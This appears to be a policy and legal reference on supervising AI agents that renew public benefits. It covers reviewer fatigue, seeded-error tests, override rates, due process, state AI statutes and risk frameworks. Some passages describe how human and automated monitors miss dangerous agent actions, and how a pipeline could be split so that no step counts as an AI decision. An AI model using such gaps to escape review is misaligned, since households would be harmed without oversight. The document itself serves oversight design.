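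Edits and favourable ratings from staff are weak evidence that review works. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which eight unemployment adjudicators in Colorado wrote follow-up questions for past claims, using an AI drafting tool in some weeks and not in others. All eight found the tool useful and thought it important to edit its drafts. Yet the tool saved them an average of only four seconds per claim, a difference that chance could easily explain. Quality reviewers who didn't know which drafts had involved AI saw no overall improvement. The adjudicators had no backlog to clear during the trial, so they may have edited more carefully than they would in a busy office.

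Deference may grow as people get used to a tool. *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024) compared chatbot help that gave people instructions, answers or both. A later essay, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026), reports that people came to rely more on formats built for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers. When the system later went wrong, that reliance made them worse at noticing even obvious errors. The essay gives no effect sizes, so an agency can't use it to estimate how quickly its reviewers will get worse. But there is good reason to test them again after several months, since a trial in the first week would measure them at their most alert.

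### What approval logs show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests from the company's coding agent, which used to ask before many of its actions. But they rejected 39% of the whole plans it showed them for approval, so people evidently do push back when they have something substantial to judge.

A 97% approval rate could be reasonable if nearly all the requests were safe. To find out, Anthropic paid for a study with 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. However, the company was promoting that check, and developers working on their own projects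 might be more careful than the testers, who were not. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approvals wear people out but points out that the automated check would still have let 11% of the commands through.

If the example agency required approval before every step, each reviewer would get about 256 requests a day and reach the fiftieth in around 75 minutes. The decline may be slower than in the coding study, because reading a pay stub takes longer than glancing at a command. Still, reviewers are likely to give more thought to one decision per case, with the documents open, than to eight separate approvals.

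Experienced users may also supervise differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the coding agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, which would support supervision by exception. But a developer can often see that a program has stopped working, while a wrongly ended benefit looks much like a correctly ended one on a reviewer's screen. Counting interruptions also doesn't show how many faults people missed.

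### Testing reviewers with known errors

A seeded-error test applies the method of Anthropic's tester study to casework. The example agency takes 100 closed renewals for which experienced staff have established the right outcome, and puts one known error into the agent's work on each. It mixes these cases into the normal review queue and blocks the last step so that no household gets a letter or a changed payment. Reviewers know the agency runs such tests, but not which cases are tests.

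Suppose they find 62 of the 100 errors. The catch rate is 62%, though with only 100 cases the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 52% to 71%. The reviewers read 16% of all cases, so:

share of errors stopped = coverage × catch rate = 0.16 × 0.62 ≈ 10%

Of 460 faulty cases a day, reviewers stop about 46, though the number could be between 38 and 52 because the catch rate is uncertain. If reviewers keep choosing cases at random, better training could at most help them catch the 28 or so faulty cases a day that they now read and approve. The agency would probably gain more by improving how it picks the cases to review.

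How quickly the agency plants the errors affects the result. If it put all 100 into one day's reviews, about one case in six would be wrong instead of the usual one in 13, and reviewers might notice and look harder. Planting five a day over a month would hardly change the error rate. The 100 reviews would take about 20 hours. Each reviewer would see only three or four planted cases, which is far too few to rank individuals.

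The errors should come from different steps and include households the agent wrongly cut off as well as overpayments. Measuring the detection rate for each type of error needs more cases, because finding 15 of 25 misread documents would be consistent with a true detection rate from 41% to 77%. The agency should also plant some cases that it knows are correct. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejected everything would score 100%.

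Reviewers can find an error and still be unable to change the outcome. If they flag 62 cases but 10 of the corrections would have reached the payment system too late, only 52 households would have avoided the harm. Following each planted case through to the step that should be blocked tests whether reviewers have the authority to stop an error, as well as whether they notice it.

A seeded test can still overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, as *Counting the Bandages* (2026) acknowledges about its own experiments. People also tend to miss what they are searching for more often when it is rare, so a catch rate measured with one agent may not hold for a more accurate one. Experienced staff can check the result by rereading cases that reviewers have already handled, without knowing what the reviewers decided. They would have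 to read about 1,300 cases to find 100 natural errors, which would take about 260 hours. The agency could do this once a year and run the quicker seeded test more often.

### When the override rate misleads

Agencies can calculate an override rate from logs at almost no cost, which makes it a tempting measure of supervision. But it combines the agent's accuracy with the reviewers' attention. Consider two versions of the example agency, and assume for simplicity that reviewers never reject a correct case:

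| | Accurate agent, attentive reviewers | Weaker agent, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty cases among 960 reviewed | 10 | 74 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 12% |
| Cases overridden | 9 | 9 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Faulty cases that reviewers pass | 1 | 65 |

The log would show the same override rate in both versions, but in a test with 100 planted errors, one team would find about 90 and the other about 12.

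A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. The agent may have improved, reviewers may have come to trust it too much, or both. The model in *Counting the Bandages* predicts that a reviewer who overrates the quality of a draft will check less and let more errors through. A run of good months could therefore leave the agency poorly prepared to catch errors when a new pay-stub layout arrives.

High override rates are not reassuring either. The Los Angeles caseworkers reported following about 70% of the chatbot's suggestions whether the chatbot was good or bad, so a manager would have learned almost nothing about its quality from the 30% they rejected. In several US jurisdictions that Green discusses, judges often overrode a risk tool's advice to release defendants before trial, and more people stayed in jail as a result. Some European guidance treats constant agreement with an algorithm as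 a sign that the human role is token. Constant agreement is a reasonable ground for investigation, but if an agency set a minimum override rate, reviewers could meet it by rejecting correct decisions.

### Where in the chain a person should decide

Many officials defend a final human reviewer as the way to preserve accountability. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, answered concerns about its child-welfare risk tool by stressing that supervisors had full discretion, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on judges' discretion when it allowed risk scores in sentencing. The best argument for this is that a person may know things that are not in the data, can respond to unusual circumstances, and can be held responsible for the result.

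There is good evidence that a human supervisor can change the outcome. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which child-protection teams could see a risk score for some reported families but not for others. Injury-related hospital admissions were 21% lower among children whose family's score was visible to the teams, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers didn't simply follow the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that the algorithm would have done worse by itself, though the trial had no group in which it decided alone.

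That trial was very different from the example agency's process. About five people discussed each referral, they had information the algorithm lacked, and the score left the decision to them. At the agency, a renewal reviewer works alone, checking a decision the agent has already made against a file the agent assembled. Requiring the reviewer's signature would reproduce very little of what helped the teams.

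It could also put the blame on the wrong person. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green argues that the chief and the vendors bore more of the responsibility because they had chosen to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, makes the more basic objection that choices about goals, data and trade-offs have already shaped a result by the time a person sees it. He uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible outcome when the real authority lies in the system's design. If the example agency's managers tell the agent to close any renewal when a requested document hasn't arrived within ten days, a reviewer who sees no document on day eleven will confirm the closure.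 Every such review will be correct under the rule, even if many households mailed their papers on time and the mailroom was slow to scan them.

This argument is strongest for harm that a system causes while working as intended. It is weaker for mistakes like the misread pay stub, which a reviewer can find by starting with the household's documents. Santoro's main example is an imaginary city platform that sets its own intermediate goals, but a renewal agent has less freedom because law and regulation fix most of the eligibility rules. He also says that Allegheny's tool shapes decisions, but Grimon and Mills tested a tool of similar design, and the workers who used it still exercised their own judgement.

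Other proposals would have people exercise most of their judgement before the agent runs. Santoro wants officials to set limits on what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and when someone must review it or shut it down. Green would make agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and then get public approval before using it. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) starts with the earlier question of whether the state should use AI for the task at all. In the terms of *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), these proposals put people "over the loop", where they set objectives and review overall performance. Prior approval puts them "in the loop", and supervision by exception puts them "on the loop".

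Deciding beforehand lets people make one careful choice that applies to every case. If the agency holds any renewal in which a household's income appears to have doubled, it could catch nearly all of the first day's pay-stub errors, far more than random review would. But people have to foresee the problem. If the agent had read weekly pay as fortnightly, incomes would have appeared to halve and the rule would have held none of those cases. The rule would also hold renewals from households whose income really had doubled, and somebody would have to read those files. A committee can also approve a policy without much thought, just as a reviewer can approve a case.

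To find out how much of Santoro's objection applies to its own work, the example agency could add to the seeded test some cases where the agent correctly followed a bad instruction, such as the ten-day rule. If reviewers catch most of the misread pay stubs but pass nearly all of the bad-instruction cases, more review at the end of the process won't protect the households. Someone will have to question the instructions before the agent starts using them.

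## Establishing which steps the law reserves to a person

Before an agency decides which steps to assign to people, it has to find out which ones the law already reserves to them. The Constitution limits how a state may take a benefit away, and federal programme rules limit who may determine eligibility. Some state statutes on government AI also require a person to review a system's output. Judges and legislators wrote many of these rules to address other problems, and an agent can comply with one while breaking another.

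### What due process requires

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from depriving anyone of property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to people already receiving welfare. New York City had been ending benefits once a caseworker found a recipient ineligible and a supervisor agreed. Recipients could object in writing, but they could not appear in person until after the payments stopped. The Court held that before benefits end, recipients must get notice with reasons and a chance to speak, present evidence and question adverse witnesses, and they may bring their own lawyer. An impartial official who took no part in the original decision must then base the ruling on the evidence from the hearing and give reasons.

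In *Goldberg*, the Court held the city's procedure unconstitutional even though two people had examined each case. An agency therefore can't defeat a due process claim just by showing that a reviewer approved the agent's work. *Goldberg* reserves the hearing to a person, but it does not require a person to make the first decision.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court let the government stop Social Security disability payments before a hearing. It weighed the private interest, the government's interest (including cost), and the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, together with the likely value of extra safeguards. Disability payments did not depend on financial need, and the decisions rested largely on medical reports, which the justices thought less open to dispute than a judgement of someone's honesty. Food assistance is closer to *Goldberg* in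 that the recipients are poor, but a misread pay stub is closer to the evidence in *Mathews*, and a state could argue that exchanging documents would correct the error as well as a hearing would.

When one configuration makes thousands of decisions, the risk of error is easier to measure, but the overall rate can hide a much higher risk for some households. The Court in *Mathews* looked at the general run of cases rather than rare exceptions. At the example agency, the pay-stub fault raises the overall error rate by about three percentage points, but a household with a member who works for the affected employer is almost certain to get a wrong income figure. A court that considered only the average could find the risk tolerable, but it could hardly do so if it considered those households separately.

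The parties in *Mathews* had a similar dispute over how often disability decisions were reversed. Their figures ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on whether they counted all decisions or only appealed ones. An agency can avoid much of this argument by having experienced staff reread a random sample of adverse actions, including those nobody appealed.

An agency can also calculate the value of an extra safeguard. Suppose 500 of the example agency's 6,000 daily renewals end or reduce a benefit, and 50 of those are wrong. Reviewing all 500 would take 100 hours, about half of the reviewers' combined time each day. At the 62% catch rate from the seeded-error test, they would find 31 of the errors, which works out to just over three hours of review for each household helped. The agency already employs the reviewers, so it would struggle to call this an excessive burden.

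Correcting the configuration costs even less, because one repair protects every later household. A successful appeal corrects only one household's benefit, and the system keeps making the same mistake until someone repairs it. This strengthens the argument that due process should include testing the system as well as hearing individual complaints. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge in Idaho found that a tool used to set care budgets for Medicaid recipients with developmental disabilities violated due process because it was unreliable, partly owing to the poor data behind it.

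An instruction to the agent may also be a rule that the public has a right to comment on. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the department from using an algorithm to set home-care hours, because the department had adopted it without proper public notice and comment. The instruction to close a file after ten days, discussed earlier, could face the same challenge if it changes what households must do to keep a benefit. State procedure laws differ, and an instruction that only repeats an existing regulation would be much safer.

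Renewals have weaker constitutional protection in some programmes. SNAP benefits last for a fixed certification period, and in *Banks v. Block* (1983) a federal appeals court held that recipients have no property interest in benefits after that period. Medicaid coverage continues until the state finds the person ineligible. So closing a renewal could raise a stronger due process claim in Medicaid than in SNAP, although SNAP's statute and regulations still protect the household.

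### Who must determine eligibility in federal programmes

The Food and Nutrition Act, which governs SNAP, requires states to use merit-system staff, public employees hired and promoted under civil-service rules, to certify households. The regulations assign the interview and the eligibility determination to those employees. The requirement predates AI agents and was a protection against patronage and outsourcing, so it concerns who employs the decision-maker. An AI agent is not an employee, so on the ordinary reading it can't make the determination.

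States already let software do part of this work. Fixed-rule systems calculate the benefit, and when the federal government adjusts SNAP amounts each October, computers update households' benefits without a worker opening every file. Those updates involve no judgement about the household, but an agent that decides whether a pay stub covers one week or two is making a judgement that a merit-system worker used to make.

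Reviewing a sample would not satisfy the SNAP rule, because most households would not get a determination from the kind of worker the rule requires. If all of the example agency's renewals were for SNAP, it would need the 188 reviewers calculated earlier, or a much slower agent. A handful of employees could approve the results in bulk, but while this might look compliant in the log, it would fail a test of meaningful supervision.

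Medicaid's rule leaves more room for automation. A state's Medicaid agency may delegate eligibility determinations only to a government agency with merit personnel standards, which keeps the authority inside government without requiring an employee to examine every case. Federal rules also require states to renew coverage from data they already hold, where they can, before asking the person for anything. Many states do this automatically. A state therefore has a fairly strong legal basis for letting an agent continue Medicaid coverage, but not for letting it end coverage. If a single renewal covers both programmes, the agency must keep a merit-system employee involved in the SNAP part even when an agent can complete the Medicaid part alone.

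A state needs approval from the US Department of Agriculture before it uses federal SNAP money for a system that will cost $6 million or more in federal and state funds. An agency that turns on agent features in software it already owns may stay below that threshold. To get Medicaid's larger federal share, which covers 90% of development costs and 75% of operating costs, a state needs federal approval no matter how much the system costs.

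SNAP's separate rule on major changes applies regardless of cost. A state must notify USDA at least 120 days before it substantially increases its reliance on automated systems for work that merit-system staff used to do. It must also collect information on how the change affects households and payment accuracy. Moving steps 3 to 7 of the example agency's decision chain to an agent would almost certainly count as such an increase. If the state signs a contract first and notifies USDA afterwards, it could be in breach before the agent has handled a case.

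In April 2024, USDA published a framework for state use of AI in public benefits, and the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published a similar plan for the programmes it funds. Both responded to an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Neither document had the force of a regulation. Their advice on testing, notice and human alternatives may still help an agency, but it can't cite them as current federal requirements. The revocation did not affect the statutes and regulations behind the merit-system and approval rules.

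### What the state statutes require

Montana has the strictest review duty among the main state statutes. Montana Code Annotated's *Required review* (2025) applies whenever an AI system produces a recommendation or decision that "could impact the rights, duties, or privileges and immunities of a person". A person "in an appropriate responsible position" must review that recommendation or decision and be able to reject or change it. The definition in the Montana Legislature's *An Act Limiting the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) restricts this role to state officers and public employees with reasonable training in AI's uses and limitations. This excludes a vendor's staff, but the definition apparently does not require public employees to have experience with the work they review, such as calculating a household's income.

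Reviewing only a sample would not meet this duty, which applies to each recommendation or decision. The duty also covers approvals, although the example the bill's sponsor gave the Flathead Beacon was an AI finding that someone didn't qualify for Medicaid. The timing is less clear because the statute sets no deadline for the review. An agency could argue that a check the following week is enough if the reviewer can still change the result, but a household might go without food in the meantime. The safer reading is that review must happen before the decision takes effect, since a reviewer can't really reject a decision that has already caused harm.

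Montana's definition of AI covers only systems based on machine learning, which creates a gap for systems built from several parts. If a machine-learning system reads the pay stub and conventional software applies the income limit, an agency could claim that the AI produced no decision. The better answer is that the income figure was a recommendation that could affect the household's rights. Otherwise an agency could avoid the duty by having conventional software perform the last step.

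New York enacted a human review requirement in 2024 and repealed it before it took effect. The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), known as the LOADinG Act, would have barred agencies from using automated systems for public assistance without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Reviewers would have needed to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it, and have the authority to change its decisions. These conditions come close to this reference's definition of meaningful supervision, but they don't cover time or include any test of performance.

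The duty applied to the system as a whole, so an agency could have argued that continuous sampling satisfied it. The definition of public assistance excluded "any federal program that is administered by the federal government or the state", which would have removed SNAP, and probably Medicaid, from the public-assistance trigger. Another clause could still have covered both, because it applied to any function with a material impact on a person's rights or welfare.

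The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2025) removed the review duty and the accompanying impact assessments. The governor signed it on 14 February 2025, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act amended*. The legislature then legislated again, passing a broader bill on automated decisions and impact assessments that became law on 19 December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07599* (2025). Less than two months later, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the state technology law* (2026) repealed that law's main provisions as well. WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*, a table of state statutes, still describes the original New York requirements, so an agency should read the amended law before relying on a summary.

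New York's remaining restrictions could limit an agent more than a review duty would. Until July 2028, the use of AI may not result in the "transfer of existing duties and functions" from state employees to an AI system. The definition of AI expressly includes systems that affect eligibility for government benefits, but it leaves out simple rule-based automation. If an agent takes over reading pay stubs from caseworkers, the agency has arguably transferred a duty, even if someone carefully reviews the results. The agency's best reply would be that the agent only assists and employees keep the function.

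The original LOADinG Act also protected duties that employees would ordinarily perform in the future. The 2025 amendment dropped that protection, which may allow agents to take on new work, such as the additional eligibility checks due in 2027. The 2026 amendment also bans counties, cities and other local bodies from transferring existing duties. This affects benefits because counties do much of New York's SNAP and Medicaid casework.

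Kentucky lets officials decide how much review each use of AI needs. The Kentucky Legislature's *Duties of Artificial Intelligence Governance Committee* calls for policies under which people review and intervene in "all outcomes" of generative and high-risk systems, to a degree that depends on the use and its risk. The link to risk allows the amount of review to vary, although "all outcomes" could mean that a person must see every result. Reviewing a documented sample of results is probably enough for low-risk work but harder to defend when a system ends someone's benefits. An agency must also disclose how much people were involved in a decision and offer a way to appeal consequential decisions. A state that reviews 16% of cases should therefore publish that figure rather than report only "human oversight."

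The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since September 2025, does not require anyone to review individual cases. It applies stricter standards to "heightened scrutiny" systems, which are intended to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a controlling factor in one. A decision is consequential if it materially affects a person's access to a government service. The state's technology department must write a code of ethics that addresses human oversight, and minimum standards for risk management. Agencies must assess a heightened scrutiny system's limitations and risk of unlawful harm, but these assessments are confidential.

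A Texas agent could stay in the stricter category even if an agency added a reviewer. An output is a controlling factor if it is the "principal basis" of a decision, meaning that no person reviews it or meaningfully considers it, or if it can alter the outcome. An agent's income figure can alter the outcome even when someone looks at it. Texas's other 2025 law, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, requires agencies to tell people when they are dealing with AI and bans government social scoring, but it does not require casework review.

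The Maryland General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2024* (2024) requires agencies to inventory their high-risk systems and record whether each one makes decisions independently or supports them. High-risk systems include those whose output "serves as a basis for decision or action" likely to affect access to critical resources. Agencies must also carry out impact assessments. The state's technology department sets policies for using these systems, so agencies have to consult those policies to find out how much review is required.

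| State law | What triggers the duty | Who reviews, and when | Would a sample satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana HB 178, in force | A recommendation or decision that could affect a person's rights or duties | A trained public employee or officer; no time given | No |
| New York LOADinG Act as enacted, review duty repealed | Automated systems used for public assistance, or with a material impact on rights or welfare | Trained people with power to alter decisions; continuing review | Arguably |
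| New York law as amended in 2025 and 2026, job protections until July 2028 | AI taking over employees' existing duties | No reviewer named; the ban applies whether or not anyone reviews | No, review doesn't cure a transfer |
| Kentucky SB 4, in force | Outcomes from generative or high-risk AI | People and timing depend on state policy for the use | Possibly, according to risk |
| Texas SB 1964, in force | AI that makes or controls a consequential decision | No case reviewer named; the agency assesses the system | Yes, unless the state's standards require more |
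| Maryland SB 818, in force | High-risk AI, including systems affecting access to benefits | People and timing depend on state policy | Depends on that policy |

### Which step was the decision

Suppose an agent reads a benefits renewal, finds a pay stub missing, and writes to the household asking for it within ten days. The letter goes to an old address. On day eleven the agent closes the file and the benefit ends. If the agency has promised that "a person makes the decision", it must be able to say whether "the decision" means the request, the deadline or the closure.

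The choice of which steps to reserve to a person can affect millions of people. States resumed Medicaid renewals in 2023 after pausing most disenrolments during the pandemic. By September 2024, KFF, a health policy research organisation, had counted more than 25 million people who had lost coverage. Roughly 17 million of them (69%) lost it for procedural reasons. They had not completed the renewal process, often because a form or document was missing, and the state had not established that they were ineligible. Some had found other insurance or knew they no longer qualified, so not all of these closures were wrongful. But if states had reserved only findings of ineligibility to a person, all of these procedural closures could have happened without a person's decision.

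A person who reviews only the closure will usually just confirm it, for the reasons given earlier about the ten-day rule. The closure is still the obvious step to treat as the decision, because it changes the household's legal position, is the adverse action that triggers notice and appeal rights, and is easy to find in a log.

Requesting documents involves more judgement. Medicaid rules generally forbid a state to demand paperwork when electronic data already provide the information, so an unnecessary request can be a legal error. SNAP rules require the agency to help households obtain proof, and they distinguish refusing to cooperate from failing to cooperate. An agent that treats every failure to respond as a refusal makes a finding about the household without recording it. The Missouri call-centre ruling also concerned a stage before the formal denial.

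The state statutes differ. In Montana, a request for documents could affect a person's "duties", so the review requirement may apply before anyone closes the file. In Maryland, the agent's list of missing papers is a basis for closing the file and can put the system in the high-risk category. Kentucky requires agencies to disclose when AI informs a decision, even if a person makes it.

Texas poses the greatest risk that no single step will count as the decision. Its stricter standards exclude AI intended to "perform a narrow procedural task" or a preparatory task for an assessment. A single agent that requests papers and closes files should not qualify for these exceptions, because it is intended to end people's benefits. But an agency could buy one tool to request documents, use an ordinary timer to count ten days, and let fixed rules close the file. The request would then look preparatory,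 and the timer and rules might not count as AI, even though the household would lose its benefit just as it would with the single agent.

A better test is to find the step after which the household will lose its benefit if nobody does anything more. Here that step is the request, because once the agent has set the deadline, the benefit will end if the household does not reply. An agency that applied this test would treat the request and the closure as parts of one decision and have a person check both.

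The main objection is volume. Agencies have sent automatic letters for decades, and treating each one as a decision could delay renewals for people who would have answered promptly. The review time depends on how much the reviewer must check. Suppose the example agency's agent makes 1,200 document requests a day, and a reviewer needs three minutes per request to confirm that the document is necessary and the address is current. Those checks would take 60 hours. Reviewing all 500 adverse actions, including closures, takes another 100 hours, bringing the total to 160 of the 195 hours available.

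The remaining 35 hours would cover about 175 other cases. This could work in a Medicaid agency, where renewals that continue coverage can go through automatically, but it would not satisfy SNAP's merit-system rule. The agency would also need to test the three-minute estimate on real files. If each check took six minutes, the total would rise to 220 hours and the team could not keep up.

### Whether federal policy overrides these rules

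In December 2025, President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome. It told the Commerce Department to identify such laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. It also asked for a proposed federal statute to override them, but the proposal had to exempt otherwise lawful state rules on "State government procurement and use of AI". The White House's March 2026 legislative recommendations kept an exception for a state's own use of AI.

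This exception limits what the White House would ask Congress to pre-empt. It does not formally restrict the task force, so a state can't assume that all its rules on government AI are safe from a lawsuit. But the order alone cannot cancel a state statute. The Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, for example by unduly burdening interstate commerce. That would be difficult to show for a rule that requires Montana's employees to review the state's own decisions. Courts also give a state more freedom to set its terms when it acts as a buyer than when it regulates a market.

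Rules that affect vendors are more open to legal challenge than duties on caseworkers. Kentucky, for instance, requires agencies' public disclaimers to include information about how third-party AI products work, and a developer might object to supplying it. A court could strike down such a disclosure rule and leave the caseworkers' duties in place.

Congress could go further than the order, but it would face its own limits. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that a valid pre-emption law must regulate private actors and cannot give orders to state governments. A federal ban on states supervising their own agents might fail that test. Congress could more easily attach conditions to SNAP and Medicaid funding, as it already does with the merit-system rules. Even if Montana repealed its review duty, its SNAP agency would still need a merit-system employee to determine each household's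 eligibility.

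## Finding the questions that risk frameworks leave open

Statutes and court rulings determine who must handle some steps in a renewal. For the other steps, agencies often adopt a risk framework, a procedure for working out what harm a system could do and how to limit it. An agency can follow one carefully and still not have decided how many households its AI agent may affect in an hour, or who monitors it at any given time.

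### What each framework examines, and when

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and divides the work into four functions:

- *Govern* sets policies and assigns responsibility.
- *Map* describes what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- *Measure* tests how likely and how serious those problems are.
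- *Manage* decides what to do about them.

At the example agency, mapping would identify the risk that a misread pay stub ends a household's benefit, and measuring would estimate how often this happens. Managing might add a second check, and governing would name the person responsible for it. The framework covers an AI system throughout its life, but agencies choose how often to repeat the work.

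The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21 in April 2025. It binds federal agencies, but a state can copy it. The memorandum applies to individual uses of AI, such as renewing food benefits. Its strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. A use can be high-impact even if a person oversees the decision, so the example agency's 30 reviewers would not exempt its agent. A tool that only sorts incoming documents might fall outside the definition.

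According to ML Strategies (2025), a consultancy, agencies must test AI for high-impact uses before launch, monitor it afterwards and complete an impact assessment focused on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* also lists training for the people who oversee the AI, safeguards that let them intervene, and appeals for the people it affects. An independent reviewer must also examine the use before an official accepts the risk. If the AI doesn't comply, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a written waiver and recertifies it every year.

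Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is a useful comparison because it covers supervision while a system is running. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, resist automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits count as high-risk. EU lawmakers have postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

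| Framework | What it examines | When people review |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | An AI system and its setting | Throughout its life, at intervals the agency chooses |
| OMB M-25-21 | A use case, judged by what its output does | Before launch, then through monitoring and a yearly inventory |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system | While the system is in use |

Article 14 comes closest to addressing the example agency's problem, but a person with a stop button still has to know when to press it. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to run largely without people.

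### Putting the renewal agent through an assessment

Suppose the example agency turns the OMB practices into an assessment form and fills it in for the renewal agent. Every answer below is true, and an official could reasonably sign the form.

| Part of the form | The example agency's answer | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Renewing benefits | What has the agency approved if the agent chooses some of its own steps? |
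| Official who accepts the risk | The deputy director for eligibility | Who gave the agent authority to change a case? |
| Effects on people | A wrong decision could end a household's benefit | How many people may the agent affect in an hour? |
| Appeals | A household can ask for a hearing | Who answers for a fault that began with a vendor or another agency? |
| Testing | The agent got 92% of closed cases entirely right | What happens when it works alongside other agents? |
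| Monitoring and oversight | Thirty trained reviewers and a quarterly error report | Who supervises the agent between reports? |

The agency could write a paragraph on each of these questions in a box marked "other". But staff in a hurry will probably leave it out unless the form requires an answer.

### What the agency has approved

A conventional program follows steps that somebody wrote in advance. An agent that may consult six databases, each at most once and in any order, has 1,957 possible sequences, including consulting none. Nobody can assess them all, and a sample of test cases may miss the sequence the agent follows when a household's documents are unusual.

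The agency can instead approve boundaries, listing the databases the agent may read, the records it may change and the messages it may send, and forbidding everything else. Six permissions are much easier to assess than 1,957 routes. But the risk can change even if the boundaries don't, for instance when a vendor replaces the model behind the agent. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU Act tacitly assumes a system with clear limits at launch and a fairly stable level of risk, which describes agents poorly.

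The form therefore needs to list the changes that end the approval, such as a new model, a new database or a rewritten instruction. OMB already requires federal agencies to reassess a waiver when the conditions of use change significantly, and the example agency could apply that rule to ordinary approvals too. It should be more careful with OMB's advice to streamline approvals for closely related uses, because a mistake by an agent that can end benefits does far more harm than a mistake by a similar agent that can only continue them.

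This question is easier to answer for a benefits agent than for a general office assistant. The agency can fix the order of the eight steps and let the agent use its judgement only within each step, mainly to read documents and follow up on discrepancies. This would reduce flexibility somewhat, but most renewals don't need it.

### Where the agent's authority comes from

Caseworkers get their authority from the job they hold, the supervisor who assigns their cases and the login that limits which records they can open. An agent may have only the login, and the person who created it may be a technician with no role in benefits policy.

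OMB encourages agencies to let the official accountable for a programme's results accept the risk of using AI in it. OMB keeps that decision separate from the security approval that allows a computer system to run. The example agency could therefore have signatures from the deputy director and the security office but no document stating that the agent may end a household's benefit.

In MeriTalk's *With Agentic AI, Agencies Ask, ‘Can It, Should It, May It?’*, Jennifer Franks of the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, suggests a way to find this gap. Agencies would ask whether an agent has the authority to act, as well as whether it can and should. She would treat the agent as an identity that can exercise authority.

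According to Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, World Bank specialist Marie Eichholtzer has set out what a record of that authority should contain. The record should name the party the agent acts for, the person who granted the authority and the agent that holds it. It should also state what the agent may do and within what limits, whether it may act alone or jointly, whether the grant is still valid, and whether the agent can pass the authority on. Eichholtzer was discussing agents that act for citizens and businesses, but the list suits a state's own agent too. The example agency's record might authorise version 4 of the renewal agent to continue benefits and request documents until 30 June, and forbid it to end a benefit or delegate work to another agent.

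Writing such an entry is easier than enforcing it. Eichholtzer rated governments as strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, but described the means of checking that an action falls within an agent's authority as still "to be built". According to the law firm Pillsbury, a NIST project is exploring how to authenticate agents and define their permissions. The project may lead to a demonstration, but it creates no binding rule.

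Good credentials would prove that someone gave the agent a permission, but not that this person had the legal power to give it. In SNAP, for example, the deputy director can't waive the merit-system rule.

### How much the agent may do in an hour

An impact assessment can accurately describe the harm to one household but leave out how many households a single fault could affect. This omission matters most in pilots. OMB exempts a pilot from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies it. People should be able to opt in or out when possible, and the agency must still apply the practices where practicable.

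Even in a short pilot of two weeks, or ten working days, the example agency's agent would handle 60,000 renewals at full speed. A state that copies the exemption should therefore limit a pilot by the number of households as well as by its length.

Among the newer documents, NASCIO's report on agentic AI comes closest to an hourly limit. Its list of security practices for agents, adapted from the software security organisation OWASP, includes limits on how often an agent may use a tool and how much it may spend. If the agent exceeds a limit, software slows it or shuts it down.

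These ceilings protect well against runaway costs and some attacks, but they can miss an ordinary mistake. With the pay-stub fault, the agent queries the same databases and spends the same amount as usual, but it ends or reduces more benefits. If the example agency normally takes about 500 adverse actions a day, or 62 an hour, the fault could add another 22. A limit on adverse actions might catch that increase, but a limit on queries almost certainly wouldn't.

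The official who accepts the risk should choose the number and sign it, rather than leaving it to a technician configuring the software. The number determines how many people the agency is prepared to harm before it reacts.
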